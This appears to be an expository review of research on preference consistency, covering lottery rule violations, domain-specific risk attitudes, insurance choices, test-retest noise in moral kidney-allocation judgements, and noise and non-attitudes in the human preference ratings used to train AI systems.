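| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | 0 | 30 | 9 | 0 |
| Lottery 2 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 30 |

Both lotteries offer a 20 per cent chance of 30 euros, but Lottery 1 offers a 42 per cent chance of 9 euros and Lottery 2 only a 38 per cent chance, so dominance requires choosing Lottery 1. Yet someone who chooses Lottery 1 has a 20 per cent chance of winning nothing and seeing that Lottery 2 would have paid 30 euros. She may deliberately choose Lottery 2 to avoid that regret.

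Endorsement varied much more than in Ohio: 83 per cent for dominance, 68 for transitivity, 54 for consistency and 40 for branch independence. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the participant ended up endorsing the rule and changing her choices to obey it, and as intentional if she ended up not endorsing the rule and still breaking it. When they looked at each participant's behaviour towards each rule, they found no violations in 59 per cent of cases and behaviour that was hard to interpret in 16 per cent. In the remaining quarter, about 70 per cent of the violations were intentional and 30 per cent were mistakes. The intentional share was 91 per cent for branch independence but only 45 per cent for dominance.

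"Intentional" may be too strong for some of these cases. In about 70 per cent of the cases that Herweg and colleagues labelled intentional, the participant endorsed the rule neither at the start nor at the end, so a participant could get that label without changing anything. Some surely meant to reject the rule, but others may have had no view about it, or may have expected to follow it anyway but wanted to make their own choices.

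### Reconsidered retirement plans

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked people directly whether their choices ought to match. They gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. Some questions offered the same gambles in different forms, for example as two stages of chance in one question and as a single stage with the same overall odds in another. When a student chose differently in the two, the researchers showed her both answers together and asked whether it made sense to choose the same in both questions or to choose differently. She could then change one answer, both or neither.

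Among the 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later, inconsistencies between such questions fell from 22.4 per cent of those possible at the start to 8.4 per cent at the end, and circular choices fell from 38.1 to 5.3 per cent. About half of the pairs that students reviewed were already consistent. Students changed only 1.9 per cent of those, against 46 per cent of the inconsistent ones, so they were not changing answers merely because someone had asked. Reconsidering mostly made their answers less erratic, and Benjamin and colleagues found no sign that it made students more cautious or bolder on average.

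Students did not become more consistent on one rule, that people should ignore outcomes that could have happened but didn't. This fits the evidence from the Allais problem, where winning nothing may seem worse to someone who has turned down a guaranteed $500,000. Many people may care about what they could have had, and may not regard this as a mistake even after thinking it over.

### Why the results differ

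The two studies counted different people. Nielsen and Rehbeck let participants reconsider only when they had broken a rule they had endorsed, so they left out anyone who rejected the rule from the start. When Herweg and colleagues left such people out of their own data, the share of intentional violations fell by about 30 percentage points for every rule, including a fall from 73 to 43 per cent for transitivity. Both ways of counting are legitimate. The narrower count shows whether people who want to follow a rule regard breaking it as a mistake, while the broader one also includes people who never wanted to follow it.

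Even with the narrower count, mistakes clearly outnumbered intentional violations only for dominance. The control rules may explain part of the remaining gap, because a sensible rule looks more appealing beside an absurd one. But without control rules, nobody can tell how many participants would have agreed to any rule. The Bonn experiment also described the rules more precisely, which may be another reason for the lower endorsement there.

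How the lotteries were displayed mattered less than Herweg and colleagues had expected. They showed another 112 people the same lotteries in the plain format of the Ohio experiment, without lining up the outcomes. For transitivity, consistency and branch independence, between 71 and 87 per cent of the clear violations were still intentional. But nobody violated dominance when the plain lists made the better lottery easy to spot, whereas 52 per cent had done so at least once in the main experiment. The plain lists also hid the possible regret, so this result doesn't show whether the earlier dominance violations came from confusion or from a wish to avoid regret.

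Complexity may explain why people change their choices for some rules more than for others. Bayle and colleagues point out that dominance, independence and branch independence all involved mixtures of lotteries in the Ohio experiment, while transitivity and the menu rule did not. People may endorse a rule about mixtures because it sounds sensible, but not see what it requires in a particular choice. Complexity can't be the whole explanation, because consistency is the simplest rule and participants still broke it more often than some of the others. The lotteries also differed between rules, and some of those for transitivity included an option clearly better than the rest, which made violations easy to recognise as slips.

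### Applying the test outside the laboratory

A change of mind is good evidence of a mistake only if the person made it freely and understood the conflict. Someone may change her choices because she thinks the experimenter wants her to, which Benjamin and colleagues call the central limitation of all such methods. Someone else may keep her choices because she did not follow the explanation, and she would then count as rational under Gilboa's definition. The test is therefore most reliable when people can say why they changed or kept a choice, as Savage could.

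The results also give little support to policies that correct everyone's choices in the same way. Dietrich and colleagues point out that such a policy needs a standard of error that almost everyone accepts. Savage's rule does not meet this condition, since two in five of Humphrey and Kruse's participants broke it even after reading the arguments. Transitivity comes closer, but most of the clear violations of it in Bonn were intentional.

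An assistant that advises one person needs less agreement. It could show Ruth her choices on the two insurance pages side by side and make it as easy to keep both as to change one. It could also sometimes ask about pairs of choices that already agree, as Benjamin and colleagues did, so that asking does not imply she did something wrong. If she says the ticked box misled her, the assistant learns which choice to disregard. If she keeps both choices, it learns much less, because she may be busy or may not have seen the conflict.

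Differences between areas of life are harder to test in this way. In the experiments, only money was at stake, and the researchers had already decided which lotteries counted as the same, so a participant could hardly object that they were for different people. If the assistant asked Ruth why she edits letters gently and reports bluntly, she could answer that the letters are for her aunt and the reports are for a client, and she would have no mistake to correct.

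Her insurance and her shares are a less obvious case. She might be surprised to see them side by side and decide to sell some of the shares. But she could keep both without breaking any of the six rules.

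## How much preferences differ between areas of life

Ruth's mix of phone insurance and volatile shares would surprise many economists. In their models, they usually assume that each person has one attitude to risk, estimate it from one kind of decision, and use it to predict others. These predictions will be poor if attitudes to risk are domain-specific, meaning that a person's attitude in one area of life, such as money or health, doesn't hold in others. Researchers have studied whether preferences are domain-specific more thoroughly for risk than for any other preference.

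### Risky activities in five areas

Much of the evidence comes from the Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) questionnaire, which Weber, Blais and Betz (2002) introduced in *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*. Respondents rate how likely they would be to do risky things in five areas of life. Early versions included co-signing a friend's car loan (money), driving home after three drinks (health and safety), bungee jumping (recreation), cheating in an exam (ethics), and speaking up about an unpopular issue at a party (social life). Respondents can also rate how risky each activity seems and how much they would gain from it.

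People who take large risks in one area may avoid them in another. In 2006, Hanoch, Johnson and Wilke found that bungee jumpers and others who take big recreational risks can be quite cautious with money. Willingness to take risks can also differ between kinds of financial decision. Among 357 students at Ohio State University, willingness to gamble had a correlation of only 0.33 with willingness to invest, where 0 means that two measures are unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly. Willingness to gamble was more closely related to willingness to take health risks (0.44) and ethical risks (0.56).

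People predict their own risk-taking more accurately in some areas of life than in others. Weber and colleagues compared students' predictions with how often the students said they had recently taken such risks. The correlation was above 0.6 for ethics, health and recreation, but 0.37 for money and 0.21 for social life.

### One attitude and two beliefs

Ruth may seem cautious about her phone and bold about her shares only because she expects another breakage but thinks the shares will recover from any fall. Weber and colleagues separate such beliefs from a person's attitude to risk with a simple equation:

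preference for X = a × (expected benefit of X) + b × (perceived risk of X) + c.

Here b is the person's attitude to risk as she perceives it. It is negative if she dislikes doing things she thinks are risky.

Suppose Ruth rates benefits and risks from 1 to 5, gives benefits a weight of 1, and does whatever scores above zero (with c set to zero). She thinks going without phone cover and keeping her shares would benefit her equally, but she rates the risk of going without cover at 4 and the risk of keeping the shares at 2. With the same attitude to both risks, she buys the cover and keeps the shares. She would make the same choices if she thought the two risks were equal but minded the risk of going without cover more.

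| | Benefit | Perceived risk | Weight on risk (b) | Score | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different beliefs: phone without cover | 3 | 4 | −1 | −1 | buys cover |
| Different beliefs: keeping the shares | 3 | 2 | −1 | +1 | keeps them |
| Different attitudes: phone without cover | 3 | 3 | −1.5 | −1.5 | buys cover |
| Different attitudes: keeping the shares | 3 | 3 | −0.5 | +1.5 | keeps them |

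The difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict whether Ruth will renew the cover, but it matters to an adviser, because accurate figures would correct a mistaken belief about the risk without changing how much she likes risk. Weber and colleagues cite research which found that entrepreneurs were too optimistic about the risks compared with other managers, but didn't like risk more.

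### Were the students inconsistent?

Weber and colleagues tested the equation on 116 of their students. They first looked only at what the students said they would do. A student counted as risk-averse in an area if her score was more than one standard deviation below the average, and as risk-seeking if it was more than one above. Nobody was risk-averse in all five areas, and only four students were risk-seeking in all five.

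This is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it sounds. Only about one student in six counted as risk-averse in any given area, so few would be risk-averse in all five even if they were fairly consistent. Only two students were risk-averse in one area and risk-seeking in another, compared with about 30 if the areas had been unrelated. The researchers had picked students with a wide range of total scores, which makes people look more consistent, but the gap is large even allowing for that. Most students were average in some areas and leaned the same way in the rest.

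The researchers then estimated each student's attitude to perceived risk separately in each area. Of the 580 estimates, 231 showed a reliable dislike of perceived risk, 3 showed a reliable liking for it, and the rest showed neither. Students who said they would do dangerous things therefore mostly saw little danger in them or expected to gain a lot. Men said they would take more risks than women in every area except social life, and this difference was also associated with different beliefs about the risks and benefits. Men and women did not differ reliably in how much weight they gave to those risks and benefits.

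These results support the first explanation of Ruth's choices, but they don't show that each person has one fixed attitude. The students' attitudes to perceived risk had the same direction but varied in strength, and those who strongly disliked it in one area were no more likely than others to dislike it strongly in another. Each estimate came from ratings of only ten activities, so random error may have hidden a real connection between areas, and the study can't show whether it did.

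It also doesn't show that the beliefs came first. Activities that offer more usually carry more risk, but the students tended to rate activities as less risky when they thought them more beneficial (the average correlation was −0.46). A student may play down the danger of bungee jumping because he wants to go. His low estimate of the risk would then result from his preference rather than explain it.

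### Seven times as much variation

*A Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) scale for adult populations* (Blais and Weber, 2006) reports that risk-taking scores differed more between areas of a person's life than between people. Blais and Weber gave a shortened version of the questionnaire to 359 English- and French-speaking adults in North America, who each got a score from 6 to 42 in each of five areas. The variance, a measure of how widely scores spread, was 72.80 within people and 10.78 between them, so a person's scores in the five areas varied about seven times as much as people's overall levels did.

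Much of this variation reflects which activities the questionnaire lists rather than differences between individuals. The average score was 32.58 for social risks and 16.92 for ethical ones. The social items include disagreeing with an authority figure, and the ethical items include having an affair with a married person, which most people are less willing to do. Replacing the affair with a white lie would have narrowed the gap without changing anyone's preferences.

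About half of the variance within people comes from differences between areas that everyone shares, which can be removed using the published averages. This leaves a variance of about 37 within people and 18 between them, a ratio of two to one. (The figure for differences between people rises because the original calculation treated some of these differences as chance.) Some of the remaining variance within people is noise, since people's answers about different activities in the same area agree only partly. Based on the reliability that Blais and Weber report for each area, noise could account for over a third of it. The ratio would then be about 1.3, meaning that willingness to take risks varies only slightly more between areas of one person's life than between people.

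Perceived risk again explained much of the variation. Taking it into account reduced the variance within people by 59 per cent. Part of this reduction is due to social risks, which people saw as much less serious than the others and were also much more willing to take. But perceived risk does not explain why people were less willing to take ethical risks (16.92) than recreational ones (22.43), since they rated the two as almost equally risky (27.39 and 27.17). Someone who refuses to pass off a colleague's work as her own probably thinks it is wrong, and a low score for that reason doesn't mean she is cautious. Blais and Weber did not have time to ask about benefits, which might have explained some of the difference.

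### Insuring the car and the house

Insurance records have an advantage over questionnaires because they contain choices that people paid for. One is the choice of deductible, the part of each claim that the customer pays. Suppose a household makes a claim once every 20 years on average and can lower its deductible by $250 for an extra $20 a year. The lower deductible saves it an average of $12.50 a year, so a household that pays the $20 is paying to avoid risk. If it accepts these terms for its house but refuses the same terms for its car, and the chance of a claim is the same for both, no single level of risk aversion explains both choices.

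Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011) ran a test of this kind in *Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts?*, using three deductible choices that households made when insuring their cars and homes. They let claim rates vary by household and by type of cover, and asked whether one level of risk aversion could explain all three of a household's choices. The data did not fit stable risk preferences. Many households seemed more risk-averse about their homes than about their cars.

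The test assumes that households judge their own chances of a claim correctly. If a couple overestimates how often pipes burst, the test will count their mistake as extra risk aversion about the house, even if they have the same attitude to both risks. Records of choices can't distinguish false beliefs from risk aversion here, because nobody asked the households what they expected.

### Ranking and level

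People's level of risk aversion can differ between areas of life even when their ranking relative to one another stays the same. Suppose Ruth, Omar and Lena each choose phone insurance and investments. Ruth is the most cautious of the three in both decisions, and Omar is the least, but all three take far bigger risks with their savings than with their phones.

The test of car and home insurance examined whether levels are stable. An economist needs stable levels to use Ruth's phone insurance to calculate how much she will invest in shares, but a stable ranking of people is enough to guess that she will invest less than Omar.

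In *How General Are Risk Preferences?*, Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2012) mainly studied whether people who take more risk than others in one area also do so in other areas. They had records for 12,752 employees of Alcoa, an aluminium company that introduced new benefits in 2004. Employees chose how much health, prescription, dental, and short- and long-term disability insurance to take, and how much of their pension contributions to put into safe funds. The options within each kind of insurance differed almost entirely in how much financial risk they left to the employee, so other preferences, such as for a particular doctor, could not affect the results.

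The table shows how closely the employees' rankings agreed.

| Choices compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Short-term and long-term disability | 0.59 |
| Health and prescriptions | 0.40 |
| Health and dental | 0.24 |
| Health and short-term disability | 0.23 |
| Pension and any of the five kinds of insurance | 0.03 to 0.06 |

The correlations fell only slightly when the researchers took predicted and actual claims into account. This suggests that the correlations don't arise mainly because people who expect to be ill buy more of every kind of insurance, whatever their attitude to risk.

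Most of the correlations look low, but they would fall short of 1 even if people's attitudes were perfectly stable. Imagine 100 employees who rank in the same order, from boldest to most cautious, for two kinds of insurance. The first kind is so cheap that only the boldest employee turns down full cover. The second is so expensive that only the most cautious employee buys it. The correlation between the two choices is then 0.01, although nobody's attitude has changed.

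Einav and colleagues therefore looked for a fairer comparison. They found that employees' choices of health insurance in 2003 and 2004, before and after the options changed, had a correlation of only 0.20. An employee's choice of dental insurance was about as good a guide to her health insurance as her own choice of health insurance a year earlier. Her other insurance choices also predicted each choice of insurance at least four times as well as her age, sex, pay and other personal details did. (When the options stayed the same from one year to the next, the correlation was 0.85 to 0.9, but the researchers put this down to people leaving their old choices in place.)

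The pension was different, as all five insurance choices together explained only 0.4 per cent of the variation in how employees invested, while personal details explained 4.3 per cent. Knowing that Ruth insures her phone would therefore help very little in guessing how she invests. The link was stronger among employees who might be expected to make better financial decisions. The correlation between health insurance and pension choices was 0.08 for the highest paid, against 0.03 for the lowest paid. Higher-paid people may have more consistent attitudes to risk, or they may make fewer mistakes when acting on them. If mistakes are the reason, the figures for the whole company understate how consistent people's attitudes are.

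Einav and colleagues also tested whether each employee's level of risk aversion was the same across areas. They worked out which levels could explain each choice, and found that a single level could explain all six choices for fewer than one employee in ten. They then allowed for the possibility that employees as a group treated the costs in each area as larger or smaller than they really were, by the same factor for everyone. With this adjustment, a single level could explain all six choices for about 30 per cent of employees. Adjusting the pension alone raised the share to 28 per cent, so most of the difference in levels was between the pension and the insurance.

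Perhaps three employees in ten, then, made choices that fit a stable place in the ranking and a level that shifts between areas. Even that share may be too high, because about 5 per cent took the safest option every time and would have passed the test whatever their attitudes were. The shift in level could also come from a belief that most employees share, rather than a change of attitude, for example if most of them underestimate their medical bills.

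### The size of the stakes

Preferences may also depend on how much people stand to lose. *Different Contexts, Different Risk Preferences?* (Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu, 2018) compared five insurance choices. Three were deductibles for property damage, and two were limits on liability cover, which pays when the customer harms someone else. A deductible usually puts hundreds of dollars at stake, whereas a liability limit can put hundreds of thousands.

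The ranking of households by caution was stable across choices with stakes of a similar size, but households that were more cautious than their neighbours about small losses were not reliably more cautious about ruinous ones. Differences in wealth and access to credit did not seem to explain this, even though rich households can absorb losses that would bankrupt others.

"Area of life" may therefore be too broad a category for some purposes, because one driver can face both kinds of stakes in insuring a single car. Ruth's two decisions also differ in size, since she could lose 800 dollars on her phone and over 3,000 on her shares. But stakes can't fully explain the differences at Alcoa, where pension choices still differed from insurance choices even though the amounts at risk were broadly similar.

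### A general willingness to take risks

Preferences can differ between areas and still reflect a general tendency. In the first DOSPERT sample of 560 students, people who were more willing to take risks in one area tended to be more willing in the others, and the average correlation between areas was 0.44. In the later sample of 357, the average was 0.26, and willingness to take social risks was almost unrelated to willingness to take other risks.

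In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) looked for a general tendency to take risks. They gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking. Participants described their willingness to take risks, reported how often they did risky things such as smoking, and completed tasks in which they took risks for money. The researchers found a general factor, a single score that captures what many of the measures have in common, much as a general intelligence score does for reasoning tests. This factor was stable among the 109 participants who were retested six months later. The researchers also found separate factors for particular areas.

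The general factor came mainly from people's descriptions of themselves and was only weakly related to their behavior in the tasks. There are at least two possible explanations. People may know from long experience how daring they are, while a ten-minute game with small prizes captures little of it. Or they may think of themselves as daring or careful and answer every question accordingly, which would make their answers more consistent than their behavior. The link to smoking and other real activities is some evidence against the second explanation, although people reported those activities themselves.

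Pedroni, Frey and colleagues compared six of the tasks in the same 1,507 people in *The risk elicitation puzzle* (2017), and found that both the amount of risk people took and how they ranked against one another also varied from task to task. This was partly because people used different strategies in different tasks, and the researchers suggest that people may construct their preferences as they go. *The effect of domain and framing on elicited risk aversion* reviews earlier experiments that gave the same people several tasks, and these also found that the results depended on the method.

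If researchers measure attitudes to money with a lottery and attitudes to health with a questionnaire, a difference between the two may come from the methods. It is safer to use one method in both areas, as *Modeling decision-making under uncertainty with qualitative outcomes* did for ambiguity aversion, the dislike of gambles whose odds are unknown. People who disliked ambiguity more in decisions about money also disliked it more in medical decisions. The slope of the relationship was 0.76 among people tested in person and 0.37 among people tested online. The relationship was stronger among those who had had surgery, possibly because some of the others lacked the experience to judge the medical outcomes.

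The largest body of evidence comes from a 2025 meta-analysis by Bagaïni and colleagues, which combined data on more than 350 measures of risk preference from more than 575,000 respondents. People's descriptions of themselves and reports of risky habits were more stable over time than their behaviour in tasks, though this varied with the area of life and with age. Different measures agreed poorly with one another, so the researchers questioned whether they all measure the same thing.

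A low correlation between two measures of risk-taking is therefore weak evidence that a person's attitude differs between two areas. It could just as well mean that one of the measures is noisy, or that the two never measured the same attitude. The general factor found by Frey and colleagues doesn't remove this doubt, because it doesn't account for most of what people did in the tasks. But poor agreement between measures isn't evidence of a uniform attitude. The Alcoa employees made real choices with substantial sums, and their risk-taking differed much more between insurance and pensions than among the kinds of insurance.

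### Deciding what to disclose

Attitudes to risk may not be typical of preferences in general. For comparison, *CIDER* (2026) studied how 169 people decided whether to disclose information. What people will reveal often depends on who will receive it and why. A woman may tell her sister but not her colleagues what she earns, and tell her doctor but not her sister how much she drinks.

Agreement between one person's decisions in different contexts was 0.64, compared with 0.59 between different people's decisions. Personal taste clearly had some effect, but knowing how someone decided in one context was only a slightly better guide to her decisions in another than knowing how other people decided.

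Careless answers could have lowered both figures, so the difference between them is more informative than either figure alone. Neither figure shows how much of the disagreement between a person's answers came from the change in context. To measure that, researchers would have to ask people the same question twice in the same context and see how often they contradicted themselves.

Even so, the small difference is a reason for a system to be cautious when generalising about one person. If Ruth lets her assistant tell her sister about a medical appointment, that is little evidence of whether she would want her employer to know.

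## Telling noise and missing opinions from real differences

Someone who answers a question differently in two contexts might also have given different answers if asked twice in the same context. People misread sentences, press the wrong button, or find two options so close that their choice depends on a passing mood. A difference between contexts is therefore evidence of a context-dependent preference only if it is larger than this noise would produce. To check, researchers need to know people's test-retest consistency, which is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again in the same context.

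### How much difference errors produce

Suppose a researcher asks people whether they want blunt or gentle edits, and each answer has a 10 per cent chance of being the opposite of what the person prefers. If she asks someone twice about work reports, the two answers differ when exactly one is wrong. The chance of that is 2 × 0.10 × 0.90, or 18 per cent.

She then asks 1,000 people once about reports and once about family letters, and 34 per cent give different answers. Subtracting 18 from 34 would suggest that 16 per cent want different edits for the two, but that is too low, because errors also hide real differences. Someone who does want different edits gives different answers only if both answers are correct or both are errors, which has a chance of 0.81 + 0.01, or 82 per cent. If d is the share of people whose preferences differ, then

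0.34 = 0.82 × d + 0.18 × (1 − d).

This makes d equal to 0.25, so a quarter of the people have different preferences for reports and letters.

| | Gave the same answer | Gave different answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same preference for both | 615 | 135 | 750 |
| Different preferences | 45 | 205 | 250 |
| Total | 660 | 340 | 1,000 |

Of the 340 people who gave different answers, 135 want the same edits for reports and letters, so a system that recorded a context-dependent preference for all 340 would be wrong about two in five of them. If someone is asked both questions again and still chooses blunt edits for reports and gentle ones for letters, the chance that her preferences really differ rises from 60 to 93 per cent (assuming that neither kind of edit is more popular overall).

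The calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely in both contexts. In general, d = (D − R) / (1 − 2R), where D is how often answers differ between the contexts and R is how often they differ when the same context is repeated. Errors are not independent if people remember their first answer and repeat it. If memory cut R from 18 to 9 per cent while D stayed at 34, the formula would give a d of 30 per cent, which is too high.

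Unequal error rates can mislead a researcher more. Suppose people are on a crowded train when they answer the question about letters, and their chance of an error there is 30 per cent. Even if nobody's preferences differed, 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.30, or 34 per cent, of people would give different answers to the two questions. To discover this, the researcher has to repeat the question about reports and also the one about letters, whose answers would differ 42 per cent of the time.

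### Choosing between kidney patients

Error rates also depend on the question. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people up to ten times in two weeks which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of their two experiments, with 82 participants, almost everyone agreed on three of the repeated cases, and participants departed from their own usual answer to these at most 1 per cent of the time. On three cases that divided the participants, they did so 12 to 14 per cent of the time. Slips of the hand explain little of this, because participants were asked to confirm each choice and went back in fewer than 2 per cent of trials.

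*Moral Change or Noise?*, by Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, is a larger study of the same kind. Participants compared 60 pairs of patients in each of up to five sessions, held about two days apart. The descriptions covered eight features, including number of dependants, years of life a transplant would add, time on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new order each time. The analysis covers the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

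On average, participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair of patients 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent on two pairs in which one of the eight features favoured one patient and the rest favoured the other, and changed their answers more when the features were evenly split.

These figures understate how often two answers disagree, since either answer may be the unusual one. If everyone departed from their usual answer 20 per cent of the time, two answers to the same question would differ 32 per cent of the time. A difference of 34 per cent between contexts would mean that only about 6 per cent of the underlying preferences differed, rather than a quarter. Researchers therefore need to measure consistency on the questions they want to compare, since with a figure from easier questions, they would mistake errors for real differences.

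Keswani and colleagues also examined which factors were associated with changed answers. They estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature, and called a pair difficult for a participant if her weights gave the two patients nearly equal scores. Participants changed their answers more often on pairs that were difficult for them. Those whose choices reflected more features were also less consistent, and those who took longer to decide were slightly less consistent. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes were not just random noise. However, the result for difficult pairs fits random noise quite well, because a small random shift in judgement can reverse a close decision but not an easy one.

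### Drift

Evidence of a lasting change in preferences has to come from a trend over time. Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each participant's answers in each session and checked how often the models from two sessions made the same predictions about 10,000 random pairs of patients. Models fitted to 60 answers each would disagree somewhat even if the participant had not changed. But the disagreement grew with the time between sessions, which chance variation in the answers would not explain. The trend was weak, with a correlation of −0.12 between agreement and time.

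They then split the participants at the median twice, once by how stable their answers were and once by how stable their fitted models were.

| | Model more stable | Model less stable |
|---|---|---|
| Answers more stable | 147 people, who relied on few features and increasingly on the most important one | 49 people, who began with more features and also narrowed them down |
| Answers less stable | 55 people, who used many features throughout | 153 people, who used many features and kept changing the weights |

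Instability made people harder to predict. When the researchers trained a small neural network on each participant's own answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people in the least stable group than for the 147 in the most stable. Some of that gap is unavoidable. If someone departs from her usual answer to a question one time in five, even a perfect model of her preferences will be wrong that often.

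The change in the error rate over time is more informative. For the least stable group, networks trained on a single session became less accurate as participants answered more questions in later sessions. This happened for three of the four training sessions. Random errors at a constant rate would have kept accuracy steady, so something about these participants was changing, which could have been their views or their attention.

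### A settled view or a tired one

Suppose a participant considers all eight features in the first session but by the fourth looks almost only at the years of life each patient would gain. She may have thought about it and concluded that the other features matter little, or she may be tired and saving effort, and her choices could be the same either way. Keswani and colleagues think a system should follow her later answers if she thought it through. If she was saving effort, they suggest using the answers she gave when she considered everything.

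To remove the clearest signs of inattention, the researchers discarded sessions in which a participant gave the kidney to a patient who would gain no years of life and was certain to reject it, and dropped answers that took an unusual amount of time. These checks miss participants who are alert enough to pass them but no longer weigh every feature. The researchers conclude that choices alone cannot distinguish between the explanations for most individuals, and that studies also need to learn people's reasons.

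Timing could help distinguish tiredness from a settled view. Tiredness should build up during a session and lift before the next, whereas a settled view should last into the next one. This would not identify someone who has grown bored with the whole study, because she would start the next session bored.

The reasons people give are not a perfect guide either. At the end of the fifth session, participants rated how much each feature had influenced them. People with stable answers had the largest gaps between these ratings and the weights estimated from their choices, though the difference between the groups was only just statistically significant. They named more features than their choices reflected. A participant who says she considered everything may be describing how she thinks such decisions ought to be made.

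*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people's preferences about AI behaviour can stay fairly stable over two years. The study went back to 530 people who had described two years earlier how they wanted AI models to behave. When shown their old descriptions, 92 per cent agreed that these still reflected their preferences, even though daily use of such models in the group had risen from 5 to 32 per cent. Just under half edited the text, mostly in small ways. Seeing their own words again encourages people to agree with them, so this is weaker evidence of stability than similar descriptions written from scratch would have been.

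Judgements about particular conversations were less steady. Participants in the same study talked to four AI models, then rated and ranked them. The highest-rated model was also ranked first just 69 per cent of the time, even though only the way of asking had changed. So if a user likes a reply on Monday and dislikes a similar one on Tuesday, that is little reason to think she has changed her mind about how an assistant should behave.

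### Answers from people with no opinion

The calculation works only for people who have a preference, because an error is a departure from one. If people answer at random, their answers differ half the time in any context, and the formula fails because 1 − 2R is zero. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. It comes from someone who has no opinion but wants to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that on several issues, people's answers in one survey poorly predicted their answers to the same questions in another.

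*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the same problem affects the data used to train AI systems. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common method of training language models on people's judgements of the models' replies. Developers usually treat each judgement as a preference, but the paper distinguishes four kinds of response. A non-attitude contains no information about what the person values. A constructed preference contains some, because it shows which considerations mattered to the person at that moment. A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the procedure, such as a confusing scale or a rater who did not read the reply. Only the fourth kind, a genuine preference, should stay much the same when the wording or the occasion changes.

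They looked for examples in PRISM, a collection of ratings from 1,500 people who talked to AI models. They found 44 cases in which one person rated identical replies from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale, and sorted them by hand.

| Kind of response | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
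| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a user's view of people who lead insurrections | 63, 85 |

The examples are striking, but the counts are weaker evidence than they seem. Ghafouri and colleagues assigned cases to the four kinds partly by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar remarks as non-attitudes, largely because they think nobody has real preferences about such things. They also examined only the inconsistent cases, which they acknowledge cannot show how common each kind of response is in the whole dataset. Calculating a test-retest figure would also require the number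 of duplicates that received similar scores.

The duplicates may not have come up in the same context either. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) explain in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* that people began each conversation by rating up to four replies to their prompt, each from a different model. The same greeting might have appeared beside three warmer ones once and beside three failed replies another time. Someone who scores replies by comparing them would then give it different scores on purpose. That would hardly justify a 10 for a polite greeting, but it could explain some of the smaller gaps. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues also warn that their sliding scale, which ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and showed no numbers, adds some noise to each person's scores.

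The lack of a baseline is a bigger problem in Ghafouri and colleagues' test of wording. They used *PluriHarms*, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100 (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). Ghafouri and colleagues chose three pairs of prompts that they judged to have the same meaning, and found that a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17 per cent of cases. They attributed these differences to the wording, but nobody rated an identical prompt twice, so some or all of the differences could be ordinary error.

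The average ratings help separate the two explanations. One pair asked how to find security weaknesses in an app. Although 22 per cent of raters gave the two versions very different scores, the averages were 48 and 49, so the wording did not consistently raise or lower the ratings. For a pair about overriding the safety systems of a nuclear reactor, the averages were 80 and 65. The wording probably did matter in that case, unless the raters noticed a difference in meaning that the researchers had missed.

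### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues report that leaving out the inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. They repeatedly drew five raters at random, counted a prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50, and compared the results for different groups of raters. In the detailed results, drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on just 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3 per cent. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7 per cent of the prompts, which may be where the higher figure comes from. Even the 17 changes can't all be due to inconsistency, because a random half of the raters would probably have changed some close verdicts too.

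The more consistent half also rated prompts as more harmful, by 13 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissive judgements. This conclusion depends on their measure of consistency. They grouped the prompts by topic and, for each person, divided how much the ratings varied within a topic by how much they varied across random groups of prompts of the same size. They counted a ratio near 0 as consistent and took a ratio near 1 as a sign that the person had weak preferences or none.

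This measure can penalise careful raters. Suppose half the prompts are about privacy and half about fraud, and each topic has equal numbers of mild and serious requests. Nina rates every privacy prompt 20 and every fraud prompt 80, however serious the request. Her ratings do not vary within a topic, so her ratio is 0. Carl rates mild requests 20 and serious ones 80 on both topics. His ratings vary as much within a topic as across the whole set, so his ratio is about 1. The filter keeps Nina and removes Carl, even if he would give the same ratings again next week.

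Carl's approach is also the one that suits the dataset. Li and colleagues produced versions of each starting prompt at eleven levels of harm, from benign to clearly dangerous, and chose their 150 prompts mainly from the middle of the range. Prompts on the same topic should therefore often receive different ratings.

Repeating identical questions would be a fairer test of consistency, but excluding people who fail it could still remove the wrong ones. In the kidney study, participants with less stable answers tended to consider more features. A hospital that excluded them would be left mostly with people who decide by one or two features, and its policy might give too little weight to, say, a patient's children or years on the waiting list. Some of the excluded people may well have been careless, since the least stable group decided faster than the other unstable group, but a single consistency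 score does not distinguish them from people torn between two good reasons.

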